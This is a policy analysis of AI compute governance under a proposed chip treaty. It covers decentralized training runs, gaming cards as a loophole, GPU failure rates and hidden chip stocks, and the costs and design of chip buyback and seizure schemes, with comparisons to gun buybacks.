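According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Covenant-72B was the largest published DiLoCo-type run as of May 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 contributors took part over the ordinary internet, about 17 at a time. Their machines alternated between 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

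The run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's FLOP and no gaming cards. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 20 H100s, so every contributor would have had to register under MIRI's draft treaty.

Orion-100B is newer and closer to what a network of home cards would need, because it split one model across individual GPUs. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that it trained about 65% as fast as it would have with the same chips in one place. The run lasted about two days and processed 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of words), a thousandth of Covenant's total, so it demonstrated a method but did not produce a useful model. Its A100s also had upload speeds about 14 times those of a typical home. The developer plans to add gaming cards later.

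The record may not last. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a much larger model on the network that trained Covenant-72B. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen so soon, because the projects would have to find enough machines. The largest collaborative computing effort so far is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak speed, it would have needed 100 days for a training run of 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is 1/25 the size of Grok 4's.

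*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents a more pessimistic view, in which continued progress could make frontier training physically undetectable within a decade. Rahman finds that distributed training could already exceed existing and proposed training limits using clusters too small to register. Both concerns apply mainly to data center chips spread across many small sites. In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported the researcher Ege Erdil's view that frontier training was almost impossible on ordinary computers but might be possible across several small data centers. Training runs since then fit that distinction fairly well.

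### Plan A's estimate

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on linked ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander reports the figure in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He thinks the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many devices, but not in secret.

He does not give the size or length of the run behind the estimate, and the answer depends heavily on both. It also depends on which devices are used. The same test for gaming cards alone, with a Grok 4-sized run over six months, starts from the 32,000 H100e that a data center would need:

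| Assumption added | Typical gaming cards needed |
|---|---|
| Each card equals 0.1 H100e | 320,000 |
| Cards run at half speed at training precision | 640,000 |
| Owners leave them on for 8 hours a day | 1.9 million |
| Infrequent exchanges among 10,000 groups multiply the FLOP by six | 11.5 million |

Each group would split one copy of the model across about 1,150 cards. Slow home connections within the groups would further raise the number of cards needed. If they tripled it, the run would take about 35 million cards, more than two-fifths of all those shipped since January 2025.

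By comparison, I-Connect007's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025) gives a forecast of 3 billion PC graphics processors in use by 2029, most of them weak ones built into ordinary laptops. Plan A's five to ten percent would be 150 to 300 million of those, not counting phones. That probably overstates how many devices an organizer would need, because gaming cards make up a far larger share of the total computing power than of the devices.

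Its conclusion still holds for a run of this size. The organizer would have to recruit at least 12 million owners, or take over their machines without anyone noticing the noise, heat and electricity bills. Folding@home advertised for volunteers and reached about a thirteenth of the necessary speed.

The conclusion is much weaker for small runs. At MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same arithmetic gives roughly 10,000 to 20,000 home cards, which a popular volunteer project could plausibly gather. If better algorithms cut the FLOP needed threefold each year, the requirement of 11.5 million cards would fall to about 430,000 in three years. An exclusive regime can probably ignore scattered gaming cards for now, but it should repeat this calculation every year.

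Plan A treats growth in consumer hardware as a greater concern. If production seems on track to reach about twice today's level, the plan suggests a cap with tradable permits, a redesign that makes consumer chips unsuitable for training AI, or both. Makers could then sell unlimited redesigned chips but would need permits for ordinary ones. Alexander expects consumer computing power to double by the mid-2030s at current rates.

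*Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) forecasts that graphics card shipments will fall by 9.1% a year to 2028. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) attributes the decline partly to AI companies' demand for memory, which is squeezing the gaming market. Any growth in the next two years would have to come from faster cards rather than more of them.

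Plan A's own scenario differs because it includes an AI-driven industrial explosion. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a US cap of 5 billion H100e in 2032, more than a hundred times the world's present stock of AI chips. An economy that could build that much AI computing power could also produce vast amounts of consumer hardware.

Redesigning gaming cards to prevent AI training would be difficult, because games and AI training use the same kind of arithmetic. Makers could more easily limit a card's memory, its links to other cards and its speed at the precision that training needs. IAPS notes that Nvidia has already restricted the AI performance of some gaming cards. But games increasingly use AI to draw images, so strict limits would annoy players. Neither a redesign nor new limits would affect the cards people already own.

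### Cards bought in bulk

Gaming cards become a more serious problem when someone buys thousands of them and mounts them in servers. According to IAPS, news reports describe Chinese workshops that replace the memory on gaming cards or reshape the cards to fit data centers, and resellers that stockpile them. The US export exemption for consumer chips covers many of these cards.

IAPS simulated how many gaming cards a well-funded Chinese buyer could collect over ten years. It estimated hundreds of thousands, or even millions, and about a third as many with better enforcement. IAPS made these forecasts before OpenAI released GPT-5. It thought such a stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the frontier, and expected it to have no more than a fifth of the computing power of China's domestically made AI chips. A buyer who can get enough Huawei Ascend chips has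 little reason to collect gaming cards.

If three gaming cards equal one H100, a significant quantity of 63,000 H100e would take about 190,000 cards, or one in every 420 shipped since January 2025. Those cards would be almost useless for a frontier training run if they were scattered among homes. Gathering them in one server hall would be a serious violation, but it would also be conspicuous, since the cards would need about 85 megawatts before cooling if each drew 450 watts, like an RTX 4090.

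These installations belong in the register on the same terms as any other cluster. MIRI's limits already cover 48 or more RTX 4090s in one place. If a workshop doubles each card's memory to 48 gigabytes, the limits cover smaller groups too, because 27 cards are then enough to exceed the memory limit, rather than 54. Inspectors would have to check each card's actual memory, because the data sheet for the original model would be wrong.

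Sales records could show where to look. Nvidia supplied the chips for about 90% of the desktop cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. It sells most of them to a limited number of board makers, who sell to distributors and large shops. The regime could ask these firms to report:

- any order of more than about 50 high-end cards, with the buyer and delivery address
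- distributors whose orders are far larger than their local market could absorb
- warranty claims for many cards from one address
- bulk sales of the graphics memory that workshops use for conversions.

Most large orders would go to PC builders, film studios and internet cafés, which could easily explain them. A buyer could avoid the reports by using many shops, but collecting 190,000 cards in batches of 40 would take 4,750 purchases. The reports would be less useful for second-hand cards. Cryptocurrency miners bought huge numbers of graphics cards before Ethereum, the main currency mined with them, stopped using mining in 2022. Many of those cards have since been resold without any record.

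IAPS recommends making exporters check their customers as a condition of using the exemption. A regime could extend that duty to domestic sales without requiring shops to record the name of everyone who buys a single card.

### Would the regime have to watch private computers?

Several critics of Plan A have called its chip rules Orwellian. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten had more specific concerns. One builds home servers from old data center hardware and feared having to register them. Others disliked chips that restrict what their owners can run, doubted that any rule could separate AI chips from other processors, or worried that ordinary hardware would eventually reach a limit set for today's data centers.

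Alexander replies that the rules would fall on chip factories, data centers and their large customers, not on people with laptops. He compares them to American controls on drugs such as Xanax. Those controls require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He argues that they are a nuisance for doctors and patients but have not created a police state. He also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration made chipmakers check the identity of their customers, and of their customers' customers, and hardly anyone complained.

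He is right that inspecting a few factories and several thousand data centers does not require watching everyone else. But his comparison with drugs is less reassuring than he intends. As he mentions, pharmacies must enter each sale to a patient in a database that every doctor in the state can read. The equivalent for chips would be a list of everyone who owns a graphics card, which is what his critics fear.

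His reply therefore works only if the regime leaves single cards uncounted. That looks safe while scattered cards are so inefficient, and a threshold of 16 H100e leaves plenty of room. One reader wanted no limits on anything that could run from a normal 120-volt American outlet, which supplies at most 1,800 watts, enough for three RTX 5090s, or about 1.3 H100e. The server builder would probably be safe too, since four old V100s come to about half an H100e. Alexander's suggested exemption for anything cheaper than a $40,000 H100 might not protect the server builder, because old AI chips become cheap.

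A fixed threshold would leave less room as chips become more efficient. Sixteen H100s draw 11,200 watts, about six times what a household outlet can supply. If chips did twice as much work per watt every two to three years, a home computer could cross the threshold in five to eight years. The regime would then have to raise the threshold or start registering households. Raising it would be safe only if 16 H100e were still far too little to train a dangerous model, and better algorithms may have made that untrue by then.

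The regime's promise to private owners would be more credible if the exemption were written into law. For example, the law could forbid officials to collect serial numbers from anyone with fewer than ten gaming cards, even if the regime asks the owner of a small AI server to report its serial number. If single cards ever became dangerous, officials would need to find tens of millions of them in private homes, with no sales records for most. That task would resemble a gun buyback more than a factory inspection, and Alexander's comparison would no longer apply.

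## Whether old chips stop mattering

Chips age in three ways: they break, they become uneconomic to run, and they fall behind newer chips. Only breakage reduces their computing power, so chips that a regime can't find can remain useful until they break. An H100 that no longer earns a profit, or that no leading developer would choose for its next model, still performs as many operations per second as it did when it was new.

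### Interrupted jobs and dead chips

The most quoted failure figure comes from Meta's training of its model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Over a year, that would be

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 per 100 GPUs

Meta counted interrupted jobs rather than dead cards, as Zeoli points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026), and a restart clears most memory errors. People often misreport these interruptions as a 9% yearly failure rate.

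One bad machine can also interrupt a job many times. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors stopped training 37 times, and engineers traced all 37 stops to seven machines (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). That run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server held eight GPUs, the two causes counted above came to about 3 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. Meta logged some other GPU faults under a different heading, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

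Counting the machines that operators take out of service would also overstate breakage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a stalled job in which the software removed six machines at once. After several days of stress tests, engineers found defective chips in only two of them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that operators of a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s removed machines for slow performance or as a precaution.

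Replacements are a better measure. At Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois, staff replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. Zeoli calculates yearly replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. Because the H100 rate is based on only two replacements, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.1% and 3%.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes why Delta's GPU errors so rarely led to replacements. When a row of memory goes bad, the chip can switch to a spare row. Staff clear many other faults by resetting the GPU or restarting the server, and replace cards that keep failing. But Delta's chips were also fairly lightly used. The A100s were busy about half the time, and the H100s, which were still being introduced, about a fifth of the time.

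Heavy use does not seem to have ruined the 27,756 V100s at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. They ran at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and Zeoli reports that only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. Other kinds of fault could still have caused some of them to fail.

The worst record comes from Titan, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, reports that Titan's 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and uses this record to assume a loss rate of 0.3 a year. However, replacement GPUs installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer, and *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports many more failures in the old batch than in the new one. Heat also mattered. *SSH-Net* (2026)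 found that GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet were less likely to survive than those in the bottom cage. Titan is therefore better evidence of how a bad batch performs than of how long a normal chip lasts.

| Machine | What the operators counted | Events per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | GPU failures | About 35 |
| Meta, Llama 3 run | Interruptions from GPU or memory faults | 9 |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU run | Interruptions from GPU or memory faults | About 3 |
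| Delta, H100s | Cards replaced | 0.8 |
| Delta, A100s | Cards replaced | 0.4 |

Titan's operators also logged each GPU's serial number, location and lifespan, according to *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025). Under a chip regime, an inspector could use such a log to tell a failed chip from a missing one.

### How much of an old stock survives

Epoch AI subtracted failed chips from its estimate of Nvidia's installed stock up to 2024. It assumed that lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The 5-year mean is roughly the geometric midpoint between 2.9 years per failure on Titan, by Epoch AI's figures, and the 9 years implied by all the GPU-related interruptions in the Llama 3 run. Epoch AI calls both figures lower bounds on lifespan because many of the failures did not permanently disable the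 chip.

The choice of lifespan hardly affected Epoch AI's results. With a mean of 3 years instead of 9, the growth rate stayed the same and the total fell only from about 4×10<sup>21</sup> to 3×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, because most of the chips were new. It matters far more for a hidden stock that receives no new chips:

| Assumption | Working after 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
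| 0.8% fail each year | 98% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| 9% fail each year | 75% | 62% | 52% | 39% |
| 30% fail each year | 34% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| Epoch AI's bell curve | 91% | 50% | 9% | Under 0.1% |

A constant failure rate implies that a ten-year-old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, which becomes too optimistic at some age. The bell curve allows for wear, but its five-year mean looks too short. Google Cloud was still renting out P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and under the bell curve only about one chip in 260 would last that long. Google may have installed some of those cards well after the launch. Even so, Zeoli's estimate of seven to nine years of physical life fits the evidence from recent chips better.

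New clusters often have a burst of early failures caused by bad parts and faulty installation. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tackling recurring faults. A hidden stock of chips that have already worked for a year or two would be past most of these early failures. The same operators found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair.

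Repairs are harder to get for an owner who is hiding chips. IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). An owner who can't safely send chips back to Nvidia could take parts from failed servers or keep spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spare servers for every 60 in use, and Cui and colleagues project that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures. A violator with 10,000 chips might therefore train on 9,000 and use the rest as replacements.

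Failures also do less damage to training than they used to. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. With ordinary methods, each restart takes 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their software raises this to 80% by letting the unaffected groups of GPUs keep training. On 32,000 GPUs, Meta already spent 95–97% of the time training with ordinary restarts, so a smaller hidden cluster could tolerate fairly unreliable hardware.

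Light use may extend a chip's life. *Aging-Aware Online Distributed Scheduling for Lifecycle Carbon Reduction in Geo-Distributed Data Centers* (2026) models servers as aging faster under heavier loads, and Titan's record suggests that cooler chips last longer. Dry storage should help even more by removing heat and electrical stress, although damp can corrode the boards. All the field records above come from machines in service, so any figure for a stored chip is a guess. A regime should assume that a violator can store chips for several years and lose few of them.

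### Three years or six?

Financial analysts also debate how long an AI chip lasts, because a company spreads the chip's cost over its expected useful life. A $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years and $5,000 a year over eight, as Rajgopal explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026). Large cloud companies typically assume about six years, and their critics say three. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the biggest companies will understate this expense by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive.

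Early prices were between what the two positions would predict. According to Epoch AI, A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release, which implies a four-year life if value falls in a straight line. On the same assumption, a chip with a three-year life would keep a third of its value after two years, and one with a six-year life would keep two-thirds. Rents also fell quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts one-year H100 rentals at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. By August 2025, three-year rentals cost about $1.30 an hour, partly because longer contracts are cheaper.

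The evidence from 2026 favors the longer lives. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Most of the GPUs in Colossus 1 are from the Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. Google later agreed to rent about 110,000 newer GPUs for $920 million a month, or around $4.50 an hour per H100e. If computing power in general has become that expensive, old chips are worth more too. Duprey (2026) reports in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that current rents for older chips undercut Burry's argument.

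These prices don't settle the accounting dispute. Rajgopal points out that an old chip that still works doesn't prove that a company's books are right or that the chip was a good investment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, argues that the real test is what a chip earns after its first rental contract ends.

A low price is no reason for a regime to stop counting old chips. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.45 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 15 cents an hour. The rent could fall almost 90% from $1.30 an hour before it no longer covered the electricity. Data centers often replace chips sooner because a newer model would earn more from the same power supply and floor space. Zeoli lists major cloud retirements of chips at seven to nine years old, and none happened because the chips had stopped working.

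Someone training a model in secret has even less reason to care about profit. Electricity for the training run might cost three times as much as it would with new chips, but a government that can't buy new chips would probably pay it.

Retired chips may also become harder to trace. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes data centers replacing many GPUs about every three years, which puts millions of used ones on the market with each cycle. The paper reports running a language model with 70 billion parameters on a cluster of second-hand V100s, which its title prices at $60 each.

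At that price, a violator could in theory buy a significant quantity of 63,000 H100e for very little:

63,000 ÷ 0.13 H100e per V100 ≈ 485,000 V100s, or about $29 million

The servers, networking and electricity would cost far more. The larger obstacle is supply. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia sold only about 900,000 V100s, and nobody could quietly collect more than half of them. But A100s and H100s will also reach the second-hand market, and fewer of them would be needed.

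Loans delay some of these sales. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the credit agreements of the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale bar them from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. The agreements' expiry dates could help an accountant predict when the companies might sell the chips.

### What "behind the frontier" means

Leading developers stop using a chip long before it breaks. Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were published, and measured the time from each chip's release to the last such model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years for the five designs it could measure from the V100 onward, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. If the H100 follows that pattern, the last top-ten model trained on it would be published around the end of 2026.

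This measures the choices of companies that could buy better chips, not what the old chips could do. A hundred thousand H100s could still repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two months.

### Failure against better algorithms

Better algorithms make each surviving chip more useful. If a hidden stock of S chips loses a share f to failure each year, and better algorithms multiply what each chip can achieve by g, then

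effective stock after t years = S × ((1 − f) × g)<sup>t</sup>

This measures the stock as the number of chips needed to match it using today's methods. If 9% of the chips fail each year (f = 9%) and algorithms don't improve (g = 1), half of the stock remains after about seven years. If g is 3, the effective stock grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year, even as chips fail.

| Yearly gain (g), with f = 9% | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
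|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 62% | 52% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 101% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 times | 4.7 times | 8.8 times |
| 3 | 20 times | 150 times | 1,100 times |

Chip failures and better algorithms cancel out when g = 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the share of chips that fail each year and g is the factor by which algorithms improve. That takes a 10% yearly improvement at a 9% failure rate, and 43% at a 30% failure rate. The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite far exceeds both, so while AI research continues at anything like its present pace, it hardly matters whether 1% or 30% of hidden chips break each year.

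The holder of an undeclared stock of chips might gain much less than that if the project kept its methods secret. Some improvements also need newer hardware. A V100 can't use the 8-bit floating-point formats that speed up training on an H100, and Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main software platform in August 2025. The holder could keep using the old software but would have to adapt new methods to it.

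Even good secrecy might only delay the danger. If the holder of hidden chips learned nothing for five years and then obtained the project's methods all at once, the chips would end up as useful as if the methods had leaked gradually.

### If the project keeps buying chips

Suppose the sanctioned project continues to expand while the hidden stock gets nothing new. If both sides have the same algorithms, g cancels out and only hardware matters. If the project grows at the 2.5 times a year that Epoch AI estimates for world sales, the hidden stock's size relative to it is multiplied each year by

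0.91 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 0.36

Plan A's governments would fail to find 300,000 H100e of chips. These hidden chips would equal 3% of the capacity of a project that starts with 10 million H100e. That share would fall to 0.1% in a little over three years and to 0.02% in five.

The project may not keep growing this fast for long. Dean expects shortages of silicon wafers to slow the growth in chip production after 2027 from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. With chips improving 1.35 times a year, capacity would grow about 1.7 times a year, and the fall from 3% to 0.1% would take five and a half years.

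This is relative obsolescence, and it would reassure a government whose main fear is that a rival will overtake the project. In that case, the search for old chips could wind down after perhaps four to six years. Inspectors would do better to watch new production, since a few months of diverted new chips could provide more computing power than all the chips hidden at the start.

The project's lead is much less reassuring if the fear is that someone will train a model able to cause a particular kind of disaster. After five years, about 187,000 H100e of the 300,000 would still work. If they ran with all the project's improvements at g = 3, they would do the work of 45 million H100e using today's methods, slightly more than the world's estimated stock in late 2026. The project would still be far ahead, but this would prevent a disaster only if its own AI could detect or defend against the smaller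 model. Nobody knows whether it could. A regime that doubted this would have to keep looking for old chips until they wore out.

### If chip production and research stop

In a complete freeze, nobody gets new chips or better algorithms, so old chips stay as competitive as they were until they break. A hidden stock could even grow as a share of all working chips. If monitored chips run constantly and fail at 9% a year, while hidden chips sit in storage and fail at 1%, that share more than doubles in ten years.

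The accounting would have to continue until too few hidden chips survived to matter. For 300,000 H100e to fall below a significant quantity of 63,000, it would take:

| Assumption | Years |
|---|---|
| 30% fail each year | 4 |
| Epoch AI's bell curve | 6 |
| 9% fail each year | 17 |
| 0.8% fail each year | 190 |

The last figure is absurd as a forecast, because the chips would wear out much earlier. But the recent replacement data give no reason to expect most chips to fail within six years, especially if they have been stored unused. A regime of this kind should plan to search for at least 15 to 20 years. If secret research improves algorithms by even 10% a year, it would offset a 9% annual failure rate, and the search would have no natural end.

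Better data could shorten the plan. If inspectors monitored a million chips and examined the dead ones themselves, a true failure rate of 0.8% a year would give them about 8,000 failures annually, enough to measure the rate very precisely. They could also put a few thousand chips of each model into storage and test a sample every year, which would replace the guess about boxed chips with a measurement.

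## Buying back, surrendering and destroying chips

Hidden chips may keep working for 15 years or more, so a regime has good reason to take chips out of circulation rather than wait for them to fail. Once inspectors find a chip, they can let its owner keep using it under monitoring, buy it and move it, lock it in sealed storage, or destroy it.

### What to do with a found chip

Monitored use costs least and suits large data centers. Scher and colleagues would let most sites above 10,000 H100e stay in place and in private hands if the operator can add the necessary seals, cameras and physical security. Owners could keep running existing models for their customers. The main risk is that a government could expel the inspectors and have a working cluster the same day. Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for this kind of rush to a forbidden goal before anyone can stop it.

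Clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move into larger monitored facilities, where their owners could use them remotely. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, publishes another version of the treaty. It says this requirement would not be overly onerous, since cloud customers already use chips remotely. That is true for a startup, but a hospital might object to sending patient records to another building.

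Data center capacity would also be a problem. In the invented set of clusters used earlier to illustrate the registration schedule, clusters below 1,000 H100e hold about 1.9 million H100e in total. At 1.45 kilowatts per H100e, they would need 2.7 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of Amazon's site at New Carlisle. Scher and colleagues recognize that governments may have to build extra data center capacity first.

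Sealed storage avoids most of that construction, because a chip in a crate needs no power or cooling. It also slows a breakout, since whoever seized the chips would still have to install and connect them. Storage makes most sense as a temporary measure. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that chip security features good enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop. Once engineers had added those features, owners could get their chips back. But stored chips last well, so any kept in storage would need guards for as long as the regime lasted. Scher and colleagues suggest that worried governments could move important AI hardware to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a member withdrew.

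Destruction is the only option that needs no further guarding. But it is irreversible and wastes hardware that the sanctioned project or a hospital could have used, so it best suits broken and obsolete chips. Scher and colleagues propose a wider use for countries leaving the treaty, which would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either hand over their covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A government leaving in order to build forbidden AI would have little reason to comply.

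### What a buyback would cost

Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy chips or offer owners incentives, such as cheap electricity, to house their chips in monitored facilities. They rate these programs as very useful for finding domestic clusters of 16 to 100 H100e, but do not list them as useful for clusters of 10,000 or more. This seems right, because inspectors can already find the large sites, while owners of small clusters may need a reason to come forward.

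The bill depends on the price per H100e. Epoch AI uses a price of $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) reports estimates of $25,000 to $31,000 for August 2026. Used cards traded at around $15,000 to $20,000 that month, according to Morph's *NVIDIA H100 Price and Specs (November 2026)* (2026). A new B200 does the work of two and a half H100s, so it costs about $15,000 per H100e. These figures are rough, and IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) says that its price data do not come from observed sales.

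At $15,000 to $26,000 per H100e:

| Share bought | Stock at the end of 2025 (20 million H100e) | Stock in late 2026 (about 42 million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3–5 billion | $6–11 billion |
| 10% | $30–52 billion | $63–109 billion |
| All | $300–520 billion | $630 billion–$1.1 trillion |

As a check, Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that buyers spent about $355 billion on AI chips from 2023 to 2025, which is within the range for the whole 2025 stock. These prices cover only the chips. Buying H100s in complete eight-chip servers adds a quarter or more to the price, by Laurent's figures.

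Buying every chip would be a poor use of money, because inspectors could monitor most of the five largest owners' chips where they are. If each government paid its own owners, the United States would also bear most of the cost. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of a full buyback would be at least $450 billion.

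Subsidizing electricity would be much cheaper than buying chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 and its share of the server use about $1,270 of electricity a year. Free electricity for 1% of the late-2026 stock would cost about $530 million a year, compared with at least $6 billion to buy the same chips. Owners who still wanted to use their chips might also prefer free electricity to a buyback.

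### Paying for seized property

A government that seizes chips may have to pay for them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could gather chips using eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means market value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that this rule covers movable goods as well as land. Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, and China's also provides for compensation.

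Governments do not always have to pay when they ban a dangerous product. In 2018 the US government gave owners of bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, 90 days to destroy or surrender them without payment. Federal courts rejected the owners' claims for compensation, although the Supreme Court later struck down the ban on other grounds. Courts might also reject compensation claims over a ban on unmonitored clusters, especially if owners could still use their chips at a monitored site. Seizing the chips for the government's own AI project would look much more like a taking that requires payment.

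The valuation date could matter as much as the legal rule. A ban might make an unregistered cluster almost worthless, while a halt to production could make permitted chips far more valuable. American courts generally ignore price changes caused by the government project that requires the property. A regime could do the same by paying each chip's average price over the months before the first public announcement.

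Some cloud companies have loan agreements that forbid them from selling their chips. The law would have to release them from those terms and give the lender first claim on the payment.

### How an announced buyback changes the market

Owners who expect the government to raise its offer will wait, and owners whose chips are earning money have a good reason to keep them. Morph puts the median on-demand rent for an H100 at $4.00 an hour on November 25, 2026. At that rate, a constantly rented card earns $17,500, the middle of the used price range, in about six months after electricity costs. Most cards earn less because they sit idle some of the time and their owners have other costs. A voluntary offer at the used price would still mostly attract chips that their owners could not rent out.

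The shortage of computing power would make chips harder to buy back. The rent on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Customers who had secured on-demand chips would not give them up despite higher prices. If a government removed chips from this market, rents would rise further and the remaining owners would be less willing to sell.

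A single price per H100e would cause a different problem by overpaying for some chips. Suppose the scheme paid $20,000. A V100, at 0.13 H100e, would bring in $2,600, about 43 times its second-hand price of $60. The scheme would quickly fill up with V100s. Sellers could also buy new chips just to sell them to the scheme, since a B200 that costs $37,000 would fetch about $50,000. Google would profit even more, because by Epoch AI's figures it pays its suppliers only about $4,400 per H100e for one of its recent TPUs.

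A buyback would hardly reduce the stock unless the regime also controlled the factories. If the stock is 42 million H100e, as estimated, about 26 million of that was sold in the past year. At that pace, new sales would replace a tenth of the stock in two months.

Most of these problems have fairly simple answers:

- **A cut-off date.** The scheme pays only for chips that left the factory before the announcement, which the maker's ledger can confirm from the serial number.
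- **A fixed price for each model.** A V100 earns its owner a little over $60. This also avoids arguments over conversion. Epoch AI's price comparison credits a B300 with about 3.8 times an H100's performance, because it includes 4-bit arithmetic, while the 8-bit measure gives 2.5. At $20,000 per H100e, that choice would change the payment by about $26,000 a chip.
- **A test before payment.** A dead chip earns a lower price, as Scher and colleagues propose, but enough that the owner hands it in.
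- **Proof of earlier ownership.** An invoice, a warranty record or an entry in the regime's own register would stop people from selling stolen chips to the scheme.
- **A declining price.** The full price lasts for perhaps two months and then falls on published dates.

The declining price has to fall quickly to persuade owners to sell early. An H100 rented at $2.35 an hour earns about $1,600 a month after electricity, or 8% of a $20,000 offer. If the offer fell by 5% a month, the chip's owner would make more by continuing to rent it out than by selling right away. The regime would also have to forbid unmonitored use, so that owners could no longer profit by waiting.

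It is hard to require proof of ownership while offering an amnesty for smuggled chips, because their holders often have no legitimate paperwork. One solution is to pay less for undocumented chips and not ask how the holder got them. Officials would first check each serial number against the register and return stolen chips to their owners.

Even a well-designed buyback would mostly reach owners who don't much mind selling. Someone collecting 63,000 H100e for a secret training run would value the chips far above their market price.

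### Gun buybacks

The best-known gun buyback followed the Port Arthur massacre of 1996, when a gunman killed 35 people in Tasmania. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and some shotguns, and by late 1997 it had bought and destroyed about 640,000 guns for just over A$300 million. Those guns were probably between a fifth and a third of the country's total.

Nobody knows what share of the banned guns people handed in. New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania had kept no register of ordinary rifles and shotguns, so officials could count the guns they received but had no reliable total to compare that with. Estimates of compliance have ranged from well under half to a large majority.

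New Zealand also could not tell what share of banned guns it had collected in the buyback it held in 2019, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Police collected about 56,000 newly banned guns by the December deadline and paid owners around NZ$100 million. Low estimates put the original number at about 55,000, which would mean nearly everyone complied, but the gun owners' association put it at about 170,000, which would mean owners handed in only a third. Police had individual records only for the military-style weapons that already required a special permit.

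The price list from New Zealand's gun buyback would work for chips with few changes. Owners received 95% of the base price for a new or nearly new gun, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition.
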